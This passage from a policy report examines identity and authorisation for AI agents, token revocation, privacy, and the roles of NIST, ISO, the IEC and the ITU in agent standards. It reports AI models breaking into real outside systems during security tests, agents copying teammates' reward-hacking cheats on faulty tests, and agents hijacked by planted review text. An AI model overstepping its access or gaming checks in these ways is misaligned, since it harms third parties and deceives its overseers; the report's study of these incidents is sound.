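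A valid signature shows that a request came from a particular company or product. The group's charter excludes authenticating the person behind the agent, so the hotel would learn which company's assistant was visiting but nothing certain about Elena. The charter also excludes reputation, a vocabulary for what bots intend to do, ways to detect bots that don't sign their requests, and connections between agents. Elena's agent could therefore use Web Bot Auth to read the hotel's web page, but would need something else to call the hotel's A2A agent.

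These limits make the group's job small enough to finish. The risk is that large sites might admit only signed visitors from operators they recognise, in which case a new agent maker would need permission from each site. The charter requires the group to consider the effects on the openness of the web and to avoid bottlenecks in the design.

### What NIST has contributed

NIST entered the field in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST planned to build working examples from commercial products and existing standards. The candidates included OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

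The project doesn't aim to manage access by external agents from untrusted sources, although Hogan Lovells notes that later stages might. Starting with internal agents is sensible because a company can control the agents it runs. But a hotel in Chicago has no particular reason to trust the source of Elena's agent, which is external to it, so the project will help a bank manage its own agents sooner than it helps two strangers do business.

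In reply to a separate NIST request for information, on the security of AI agents, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems, but the systems companies have installed are still maturing. On this view, part of the problem is deployment, so another specification won't solve it alone.

On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026), the second post in a blog series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. The tenets are principles for people who design identity management systems, so they belong with the guidelines described earlier. A blog post can reach engineers quickly, but nobody is required to follow it.

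### How long a stolen token works

A service can check a signed token without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the service may go on accepting a token after the issuer has cancelled it. A thief who uses a stolen token ten times a second can make 36,000 calls (10 × 3,600) if the token lasts an hour, and 3,000 (10 × 300) if it lasts five minutes. These figures assume the thief steals the token at the moment of issue. A token stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, which reduces the figures to 18,000 and 1,500.

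Shorter token lifetimes put more load on the issuer and make its outages more disruptive. An agent that works around the clock needs 24 one-hour tokens a day, or 288 five-minute ones. For a million such agents, the issuer would have to handle about 280 requests a second with one-hour tokens and 3,300 with five-minute tokens. If the issuer went down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token would stop at some point during the outage, but only about one in six agents with one-hour tokens would.

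The service can also check the token with the issuer on every call, a method called introspection, so that cancellation takes effect at the next call. If Elena noticed the theft and cancelled the token after two minutes, the thief would have made 1,200 calls, however long the token was meant to last. Introspection adds a query to each request. With a third method, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, an issuer can notify subscribed services that it has cancelled a session or suspects a theft. Kasselman and colleagues require the recipients to stop using the affected tokens. Services that haven't subscribed aren't notified, which is one argument for shared registries of revoked credentials.

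Delegated permission is harder to cancel because RFC 8693 doesn't tie a new token to the one it came from, so cancelling the first may not cancel the second. If Elena changed her mind at 2:11 and the travel site cancelled her agent's token, the taxi firm could still accept the transfer agent's token until 2:12. This is why the later tokens in the table expire sooner.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of the damage, since a thief needs only one to book a $400 room. An expiry time limits how long a thief can keep making bookings, and a spending cap limits how much they can spend. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on keeping tokens away from attackers. Binding a token to a private key also helps, because a copied token is useless without the key. None of these measures does much against someone who controls the agent through a planted hotel review, because the agent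 still has its key and will renew its token on schedule.

### What a credential reveals about its owner

After the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. A personal agent can be involved in most parts of someone's life. If Elena's agent shows the same identifier to a hotel, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer, anyone who obtains all three sets of records can link them.

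The usual reply is that a credential can hide the principal's name, which is true, but an unchanging label can identify the principal nearly as well. The hotel needs to know that someone has authorised the booking and will pay for it, and a trusted issuer can confirm both under a random label, as in the number-plate arrangement that Chan and colleagues propose. The difficulty arises when that label stays the same. AIMS, for example, gives each agent one identifier for the life of that identity. If the agent works only for Elena, its identifier effectively identifies her. The remedy is to show each service a different label, which OpenID's login standard already allows for people.

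Even then, the issuer can connect the labels. Changing the token format also shifts disclosure from one party to another instead of preventing it. Anyone who receives an ordinary signed token can usually read its fields. Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where a service should see less, but the service must then ask the issuer what the token permits, which tells the issuer which services Elena's agent has contacted. They also want services to log a token's identifier or a hash instead of the full token.

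Accountability and privacy conflict directly in the audit log. A log that records whom each agent acted for makes it possible to trace fraud, but over a year it also becomes a fairly complete record of a person's daily life. If each service received a different label for the same person, a hotel and a pharmacy could not match their records. This would weaken accountability only slightly, so there is a good case for making separate labels the default. Law and contracts should determine who may open the issuer's records and for what reason.

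### What a valid credential does not prove

An agent can behave badly even when its credential is genuine, current and properly limited. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

In 2026, several well-identified agents did things nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their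 environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

A credential identifying each program as Anthropic's test agent would have been accurate in all four cases. It might have helped the victims find out whom to contact, but it would not have stopped the intrusions. That would have required a closed network or permissions enforced by software outside the model. The cases are imperfect evidence about delegation because the testers had asked the models to attack a target and had misinformed them about what it was. They still show that an agent with a legitimate task and a known operator can break into a third party's computer.

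Agents can also change their behaviour after reading each other's work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how misbehaviour appears to have spread among a group of OpenAI agents through a message board. The Foundation is cautious about how strong the effect was, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

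In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of spread directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fool the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check.

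Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

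Revoking a dishonest agent's credential may have limited effect if its work stays where other agents can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting the rejected work would stop the spread. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody gave a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had passed the check.

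These experiments don't show how often agents lead each other to cheat in ordinary business. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The effect was also far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

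Still, an agent could have passed every identity check, then opened the team's file and cheated a minute later with the same valid credential. A taxi firm can tell from a properly signed request for a $52 ride which agent sent it and what Elena allowed, but not what else the agent has been reading that afternoon.

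## The case for government standards led by NIST

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily make them all pay. Much of the security work on agents is a public good in this sense. Suppose the maker of Elena's agent spends a month working out how quickly a hotel should stop accepting a cancelled token. Its rivals can then use the answer without paying for it. If the company skips the work, much of the damage falls on hotels, taxi firms and other companies' customers. Each company therefore has a reason to do less of this work than would be worthwhile for everyone together. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) titled its chapter on managing AI risk "A Public Problem in Private Hands".

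The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a community group of login specialists, describes behaviour of this kind. The group wrote that "the pressure to deploy agents quickly is causing organizations to bypass security controls". Its members had seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents to use, and insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These observations don't come from a survey, so they don't show how common the habits are. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for direct access to their models. The IETF draft that calls such keys an "antipattern" has OpenAI staff among its contributors, so people inside the industry knew the risk.

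A public agency also has no product to sell. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews the comments that companies and others sent to NIST this spring. Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposes a naming service for agents based on domain names. The OpenID Foundation recommends OpenID Federation, its own standard for deciding which issuers of credentials to trust. These may all be good ideas, but each would help whoever proposed it, and a hotel choosing between them would want advice from someone with no stake in the choice.

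NIST's texts are free, so small firms can read the same advice as large ones. Private companies don't have to follow them, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect insurers and federal buyers to require it. Supporters see this as an advantage because the government can raise the general level of security without passing a law. Wallsten and Oh Lam are more wary. They warn that whichever identity design NIST chose would become the default for every other company, giving the firm behind it a lasting advantage. But they don't think any company is close to capturing the process, because the commenters work on many different parts of agent systems and no part is concentrated enough for one firm to control the outcome.

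### What NIST has taken on

NIST does not propose to write the protocols itself, a point that is easy to miss in arguments about "government standards". On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

1. Help industry lead the development of agent standards, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
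2. Support open-source communities that develop and maintain protocols for agents.
3. Advance research on agent security and identity.

Under this plan, companies and open-source communities write the specifications, while NIST brings people together, tests products and publishes guidelines. Participation is voluntary. Most of the work since then has been consultation, research and advice.

NIST began its first consultation before the launch, publishing *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January with a deadline of 9 March. It asked what threatens agents, which defences work, how to assess an agent's security, how to limit and monitor the systems where agents run, and what research or policy would help. NIST received over 500 responses, according to its slides (NIST, 2026), and Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 of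 them as substantive. In May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

The responses will inform an "overlay" for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system, here agents. A company that already uses the catalogue would get a list of changes to it instead of a separate set of rules.

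The identity concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April, asked more detailed questions. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. The promised result is a practice guide to working examples that NIST intends to build in its laboratory. In November, Galluzzo still described the laboratory project as "planned".

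In the meantime NIST has published shorter pieces, including the token guidelines in September and Booth's design tenets in October. The first post in the same blog series, NIST's *Back to the Future*, warns against relying too much on human approval. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login requests until they give in and approve one. An agent that keeps asking Elena to confirm things would train her to tap "allow" without reading. The post recommends OAuth, SPIFFE and other standards that outside bodies maintain, and concedes that agents acting for consumers are harder to handle than agents inside a company.

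The listening sessions were about barriers to adoption. NIST invited organisations in healthcare, finance and education to virtual workshops in April, especially people who buy, evaluate or install AI systems. In May, Stevie Bergman of CAISI said that adopters need to work out which system suits them, as reported in GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). One CAISI project aims to lower barriers in the three sectors with a "community engagement tool". So far, this is a modest result for a hospital that wants to know whether an agent is safe to install.

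CAISI's testing is more concrete. It is developing tests of whether an attacker can hijack an agent, and it red-teams American agent products, attacking them to find weaknesses. It has also worked with the company Gray Swan on public competitions to break agents. The red-teaming is voluntary too, so it covers only products whose makers agree to it.

### The October practices

On 16 October, NIST published ten practices, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for handling incidents in which agents exceed their limits. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The "SI agents" in the document are AI agents.

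The guidance came after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported over the summer that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing such environments. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

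NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides incident handling into preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway. The company should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in its security. An approved list might have kept Anthropic's test models away from other people's systems, unless the configuration error that put them online had also disabled the list.

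Johnson reports that the guidance also cautions companies against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents they are testing. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that month that leading companies do almost exactly this because there is too much data for people to read. Supporters of a public standard-setter hope it will advise against common and convenient industry practices, as the agencies did in this guidance.

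The definitions may last longer than the technical advice. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, so an unauthorised payment can count even if nobody has broken into a computer. But the definition treats text planted by an attacker as an instruction, so if Elena's agent bought a penthouse because of text planted in a hotel review, the purchase would normally fall outside it.

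Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The new definition does much of what they asked for, although the summer's break-ins alone would have justified writing it.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Slides for a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge and formal notices to a designated authority. The October document encourages both, but all ten practices are voluntary. By early December they had been public for only seven weeks, too short to judge whether companies follow them.

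### How far commenters want NIST to go

Most commenters want NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the trade association USTelecom among those who asked NIST to add material on agents rather than create a separate regime. The trade associations mostly want NIST's advice to stay voluntary and flexible. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. ACT, an association of app developers, asked NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a giant cloud provider.

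The Digital Chamber, a trade association for blockchain companies, wants NIST to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and also to cover agents used by consumers and government agencies from the start (Beaudet and Rufrano, 2026). This would include Elena's agent, which NIST's identity project currently leaves out.

Other commenters want NIST to make decisions that it has so far left to industry. The OpenID Foundation asked for explicit maximum token lifetimes, measured in minutes rather than hours for most tasks, and for a recommendation that AI companies offer proper alternatives to API keys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard framework for deciding who gets access to advanced AI hacking abilities, and a technical design for supervising agents while they run. Lockheed Martin and the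 AI Policy Network want a public database of AI flaws, modelled on the list of software flaws that feeds NIST's National Vulnerability Database.

Princeton researchers asked for reliability tests, arguing that critical infrastructure needs agents that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. An agent that takes a million actions a day would fail 1,000 times a day at the lower figure and 10 times at the higher one.

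Even these commenters would mostly leave the protocols to others. They want NIST to provide a number or a design that a buyer can check. A rule that "no token may last longer than ten minutes" is much easier to test than "use short-lived tokens." A single limit would be a mistake, however, because very short lifetimes make an issuer's outages more disruptive, and a token for reading the weather forecast doesn't need the same limit as one for booking rooms. NIST could make its guidelines more useful by setting default limits for several levels of risk and asking companies to give a reason for exceeding them.

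Agent developers seem receptive, at least to guidance. Anthropic (2026) called the request for information well-timed and its questions urgent, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asked for "rigorous, well-grounded guidance". Two coalitions of security and identity companies offered to help with future standards. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want durable logs that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Companies may ignore guidance, so these filings are weak evidence that they would accept firm limits.

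### Staff, speed and political direction

One objection is that NIST lacks the people for the job. CNAS writes that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that "the government is playing catch-up". Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo all worked on the concept paper. Fisher and Galluzzo also wrote the first post in the identity series, and Booth worked on the second. This overlap suggests that a small group is doing much of the identity work, though a list of names is a poor measure of staffing.

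PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted a technology vendor executive complaining that NIST's answer to agents was "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening". The identity project gives this complaint some support, because its laboratory work had not begun nine months after the concept paper. The incident practices, however, came out within weeks of the summer's break-ins. NIST can evidently write short advice quickly in an emergency, but building and testing a reference system takes far longer, and the protocols in a practice guide may have changed by the time it appears.

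Supporters can answer that NIST needs fewer experts to bring others together than to invent standards itself. It didn't have to design OAuth to recommend it, and more than a thousand responses to its two consultations gave it free advice from the companies that employ the specialists. Such advice is less useful for testing, because an agency that depends on companies for its knowledge of agents will find it hard to tell when those companies are wrong. Testing also requires staff who can break into an agent themselves. CNAS concludes that the government should build up its own abilities, including its readiness to respond to incidents.

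Another worry is that NIST may be subject to political direction. An executive order by President Trump introduced "super intelligence" as the new term for AI, and NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA officials hurried staff to apply the term across the agency's systems. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

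Restoring the old terms would not change the security advice in the October practices, so the damage to their content is small. But standards depend on stable terms, and an engineer in Lisbon who searches for guidance on "AI agents" may now miss the American documents. The episode also shows that the White House can change NIST's language at short notice, and it might be able to change more than the language.

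NIST usually works in public, which gives it some protection against pressure. It was still asking for comments on drafts in late November, when it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. If officials removed a security recommendation from a draft, outsiders could find the change by comparing the draft with the final version. Public drafts offer less protection against pressure over which subjects NIST takes up. NIST's record on encryption is also mixed, with both an admired open competition and a flawed random-number generator that it had to withdraw.

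NIST has no product to sell, but it also has an aim of its own, which is to get agents adopted. In announcing the initiative, it promised that agents will be "widely adopted with confidence". According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, described the center's job in February as developing voluntary standards that help industry adopt agents. This aim gives NIST good reason to recommend precautions that make agents trustworthy, but less reason to advise a hospital to wait a year before using them.

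### A national agency on a global network

The February announcement also says NIST aims to support industry-led standards "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The vendor executive quoted by PYMNTS doubted that the plan would achieve that dominance, saying that "standards don't create dominance: they follow it." A hotel in Portugal has no reason to share the goal, and it may also hesitate over security advice that an American intelligence agency helped to write.

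Foreign organisations can take part to some extent. Ericsson, Hitachi and Japan's national committee for the ISO/IEC group on AI all answered the request for information. But commenters don't get a vote, and NIST alone decides what to do with their comments.

This objection is strongest against a larger role for NIST. If the agency wrote the protocol that every booking agent had to use, or ran the only registry of trusted agents, other countries would depend on decisions made in Washington. Guidelines create much less dependence. The Portuguese hotel can follow NIST's advice on approved network lists, ignore the ambition behind it, and drop the advice whenever something better appears. Since the advice rests largely on standards that outside bodies maintain, the hotel would not have to replace its software.

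### Operators and victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This criticism has some basis, since the first seven practices mostly concern the operator's own systems, staff and evidence. They address outsiders mainly through one item under the second practice, a channel for receiving outsiders' reports. The eighth practice covers coordination with affected parties.

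Starting with operators makes sense because they hold the logs, can shut an agent down and can prevent break-ins before anyone is harmed. But if an AI company's test agent enters the Lisbon hotel's reservation system and copies the guest list, the practices only encourage the company to contact the hotel. They don't give the hotel a right to be told by a certain date, to see the agent's logs or to recover the cost of cleaning up. The hotel also can't use the reporting channel if it never learns of the break-in.

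NIST cannot create those rights, which would have to come from law or contracts. But it could write a companion guide for organisations whose systems agents break into, covering how to recognise such an intrusion, which records to keep, whom to call, and what to ask the agent's operator for. An AI company has little commercial reason to write that guide for the hotels its agents might break into.

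## The case for formal international standards at ISO, IEC and ITU

Portugal has no vote on NIST's guidelines, but it has a vote at ISO and the IEC, and a seat at the ITU. Its vote at ISO counts as much as China's. National members have sometimes voted against powerful countries, for example to keep two ciphers designed by the US National Security Agency out of an ISO standard. Supporters of formal international standards expect national voting to make governments more willing to write a standard into law.

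One international standard could also serve many regulators. Faveri and colleagues expect this consistency to ease trade, lower barriers for new companies and stop firms from seeking out the most lenient regulator. A start-up whose booking agent works in thirty countries could prepare one set of records for all of them. Without a common standard it might need thirty sets, a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google.

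Some engineers want a common standard for technical reasons. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* that leading companies keep duplicating each other's work on agent protocols, and that these protocols often fail to connect different companies' systems.

### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some legal protection to national rules that follow international standards. Suppose Brazil required every device with a shopping agent to keep a log of purchases. If the rule had a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, and followed a relevant international standard, it would be presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objected would have to show otherwise. Brazil would lose that protection if it wrote its own log format.

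However, the agreement covers goods, and an agent that books hotels over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services only requires members to take account of international standards when judging certain national rules. The trade argument is therefore stronger for an agent sold inside a car or a phone than for Elena's travel assistant.

Governments also disagree about which standards count as international. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies, while US policy is also open to IETF documents. So an ISO standard on agents would start with a legal advantage in the EU that it wouldn't have in the US.

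### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

ISO and the IEC handle AI through a subcommittee of their joint technical committee, JTC 1. According to ISO, the subcommittee, SC 42, dates from 2017, and the American member, ANSI, runs its secretariat. Countries can join SC 42 as participating members, which must vote, or as observers. The two organisations' shared rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, set out these stages:

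1. **Proposal.** A national body or another eligible organisation proposes a standard, and the participating members vote, usually within twelve weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five members must also promise experts to do the work.
2. **Preparation.** The nominated experts write a working draft.
3. **Committee.** SC 42's members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until there is consensus. A committee may skip this stage.
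4. **Enquiry.** All the national bodies, including those outside SC 42, have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.
5. **Approval.** If the experts make technical changes after the enquiry, the national bodies vote again, for eight weeks and with the same thresholds. Otherwise the text can go straight to publication.
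6. **Publication.** ISO and the IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

The limit on negative votes makes a draft easier to block than it would be under the two-thirds rule alone. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 21 vote yes and 9 vote no, the draft has 70% support but fails, because 30% of the votes are against it. Eight negative votes would be enough, so a small group of countries could block the draft, though no single country could.

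The process typically takes about three years. ISO (2026) listed two natural-gas proposals, both on a 36-month track. On that timetable, if SC 42 approved a project on agent credentials today, the standard would appear at the end of 2029. Projects can also run late. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for ISO/IEC 42102, a classification of AI methods and capabilities, over the United Kingdom's objection.

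The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, drafts its texts in study groups and approves them by one of two routes. For most technical texts, a study group "consents" to a draft, which then goes out for a final round of comments. For texts with regulatory implications, the group "determines" the draft, and ITU-T consults the member states before a later meeting decides whether to approve it.

### Agent projects under way

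Most of the agent projects with published numbers are at the ITU. The table lists a selection of projects from all the formal bodies, with the latest recorded stage of each.

| Body | Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T Study Group 21 | F.748.46 | Evaluating an agent's abilities | Approved, March 2025 |
| ITU-T Study Group 21 | F.748.93 | Requirements for agents to work together | Consented, July 2026 |
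| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.2211 | Security requirements for AI systems | Determined, June 2026 |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.S-AIAI | Security when an agent calls tools or other agents | Begun, June 2026 |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.aiidm | Common data model for agent identity | Begun, June 2026 |
| ITU-T Study Group 11 | QSTR.ACC | Signalling between cooperating agents | Under study, due December 2028 |
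| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Under discussion, April 2026 |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42102 | Classifying AI methods and capabilities | In development, due April 2027 |
| ETSI | GR ENI 056 | Groups of agents in telephone core networks | Published, October 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18286 | Quality management for the EU AI Act | Public enquiry, October 2025 |

The ITU's Study Group 17 handles security. In a 2026 letter to the IETF, *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI*, it counted 25 agent projects, 17 of them started in June. None had reached final approval. One project is a report on weaknesses in the agent framework OpenClaw, including prompt injection and data theft.

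Study Group 21, which handles multimedia, has gone further towards making agents work together. The ITU's *AI Agents* page describes its interoperability project as using "unified task and message objects" so that agents can find tasks and communicate. This sounds much like A2A, but the project's title mentions a framework and requirements, and two companies could meet the same requirements with incompatible message formats. F.748.46, the earlier text, rates how well an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts. That might help a hotel choose an agent but wouldn't connect that agent to Elena's.

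Study Group 11 is also working on *Signalling and protocol considerations on networking for AI-agent collaboration*, with the support of three Chinese telecoms organisations, and Study Groups 13 and 20 have agent projects too. At least five groups inside the ITU are therefore working on agents, which weakens its promise of a single text. The groups keep each other informed by letter, and in August a Ukrainian company was still proposing how Study Group 17 should reply to Study Group 21 about F.748.93.

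In July, the ITU also launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents. The group will prepare terminology, architectures and a plan for later standards. Its terms of reference exclude agent protocols, which is sensible because it can work on how Portugal and Brazil might recognise each other's credentials without designing another rival to A2A. The first meeting was due in Paris in November, though Afero, a participating security company, gave the date as early December.

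SC 42's projects are relevant to agents, though not specific to them. Singapore introduced ISO/IEC 42119-8 to make tests of generative AI more consistent. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that the project was on the agenda when more than 250 experts from over 35 countries met in Singapore in April. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems, may be more useful for agents. If the hotel, the taxi firm and Elena's travel site recorded events in the same way, an investigator could work out what went wrong with her transfer.

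ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, has looked at agents mainly as parts of a telephone network. Its *Study on Multi-Agent Frameworks for Next-Generation Core Networks* (2025) is a group report, which gives the views of the members who took part and sets no requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These will apply to some agents, such as those that screen job applicants, but they cover how companies manage and document AI, not how agents exchange messages.

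### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The formal bodies have the most to offer today in certification. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. An auditor checks that the company has a policy, has put named people in charge, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and corrects failures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Auditors and national accreditation bodies already do similar work for information security, so a hospital in Kenya can ask a supplier in Korea for a certificate that both understand.

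The company chooses which departments and products the certificate covers. Suppose the hotel and the taxi firm both hold one, and the taxi firm's software accepts cancelled tokens for up to an hour. The auditor could pass this if the firm had assessed the risk and recorded its decision to accept it. The hotel might have assumed that cancellation took effect within a minute. Both companies would have followed their own procedures, but a thief could still use a stolen token for up to 59 minutes longer than the hotel expected.

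To find that fault, someone would have to connect the two products, cancel a token and time how long the taxi firm went on accepting it. The certificate gives buyers some useful assurance that the taxi firm has a person responsible for fixing the problem, but it doesn't prove that two agents can deal with each other safely.

### What China and the United States want

China's industry ministry (MIIT) argues in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet industry's needs. More than 70 companies helped write a Chinese alternative, the seven-part series GB/Z 185-2026, which covers identity, discovery, interaction and tool use. Under the series, a registration service checks each agent, gives it a unique identity code and issues its credentials. The service can also suspend or revoke an agent's identity. Two agents must authenticate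 each other before they interact.

This is far more centralised than the Universal Commerce Protocol. It would make a fraudulent agent easier to trace and shut out, but a permanent code carries the same privacy risk as any other fixed identifier.

The series is voluntary for now. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that China plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. SESEC also thinks China is very likely to propose its agent protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU. This would fit China's aims in SC 42, which SESEC (2025) recorded as submitting more proposals, taking leadership roles and turning Chinese standards into international ones. China also planned to adopt more international standards at home. In July 2026, China's internet regulator and other organisations proposed a global initiative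 on trust and interoperability between agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026).

American policy assumes that the companies that build and pay for a technology know best which standards will work, so it holds that industry should lead. This is compatible with ISO, where the US member, ANSI, is a private organisation, but less so with the ITU, whose full members are governments.

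Study Group 17 received 221 written contributions for its June meeting. The ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026), which divides joint contributions into fractions, credits 78.3 to Korea, 72.6 to China and one to the United States. Korea and China together supplied just over two-thirds. American companies may lose little by staying away if everyone uses MCP anyway. But if governments in Africa or Asia write ITU texts into their purchasing rules, those companies will have to meet requirements they barely helped to draft.

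### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the formal bodies are slow. A version of MCP that broke existing software came out 20 months after the protocol's launch, well within ISO's 36-month timeline for a standard. The Next Web (2026) called an ITU focus group "a slow instrument" and expected companies to set de facto standards before it finished. There is also the precedent of OSI, ISO's family of network standards, which lost to the internet's protocols.

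The ITU can move faster than this suggests. In September 2025, two Chinese research institutes proposed the standard that became F.748.93, with a target of December 2027. Study Group 21 consented to it ten months later, in July 2026 (ITU, 2026). F.748.46 took only 51 days from consent to approval. But these dates don't show that the ITU could have produced MCP in ten months, because general requirements are quicker to agree on than exact message formats.

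Formal bodies can adopt specifications that already work. JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification for a vote by the national bodies. The Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation used this route for SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. MCP or A2A could follow once their formats stop changing so often. The ITU is doing something similar with FAPI 2.0, the OpenID Foundation's strict set of rules for using OAuth, which Study Group 17 determined in June as draft X.2312.

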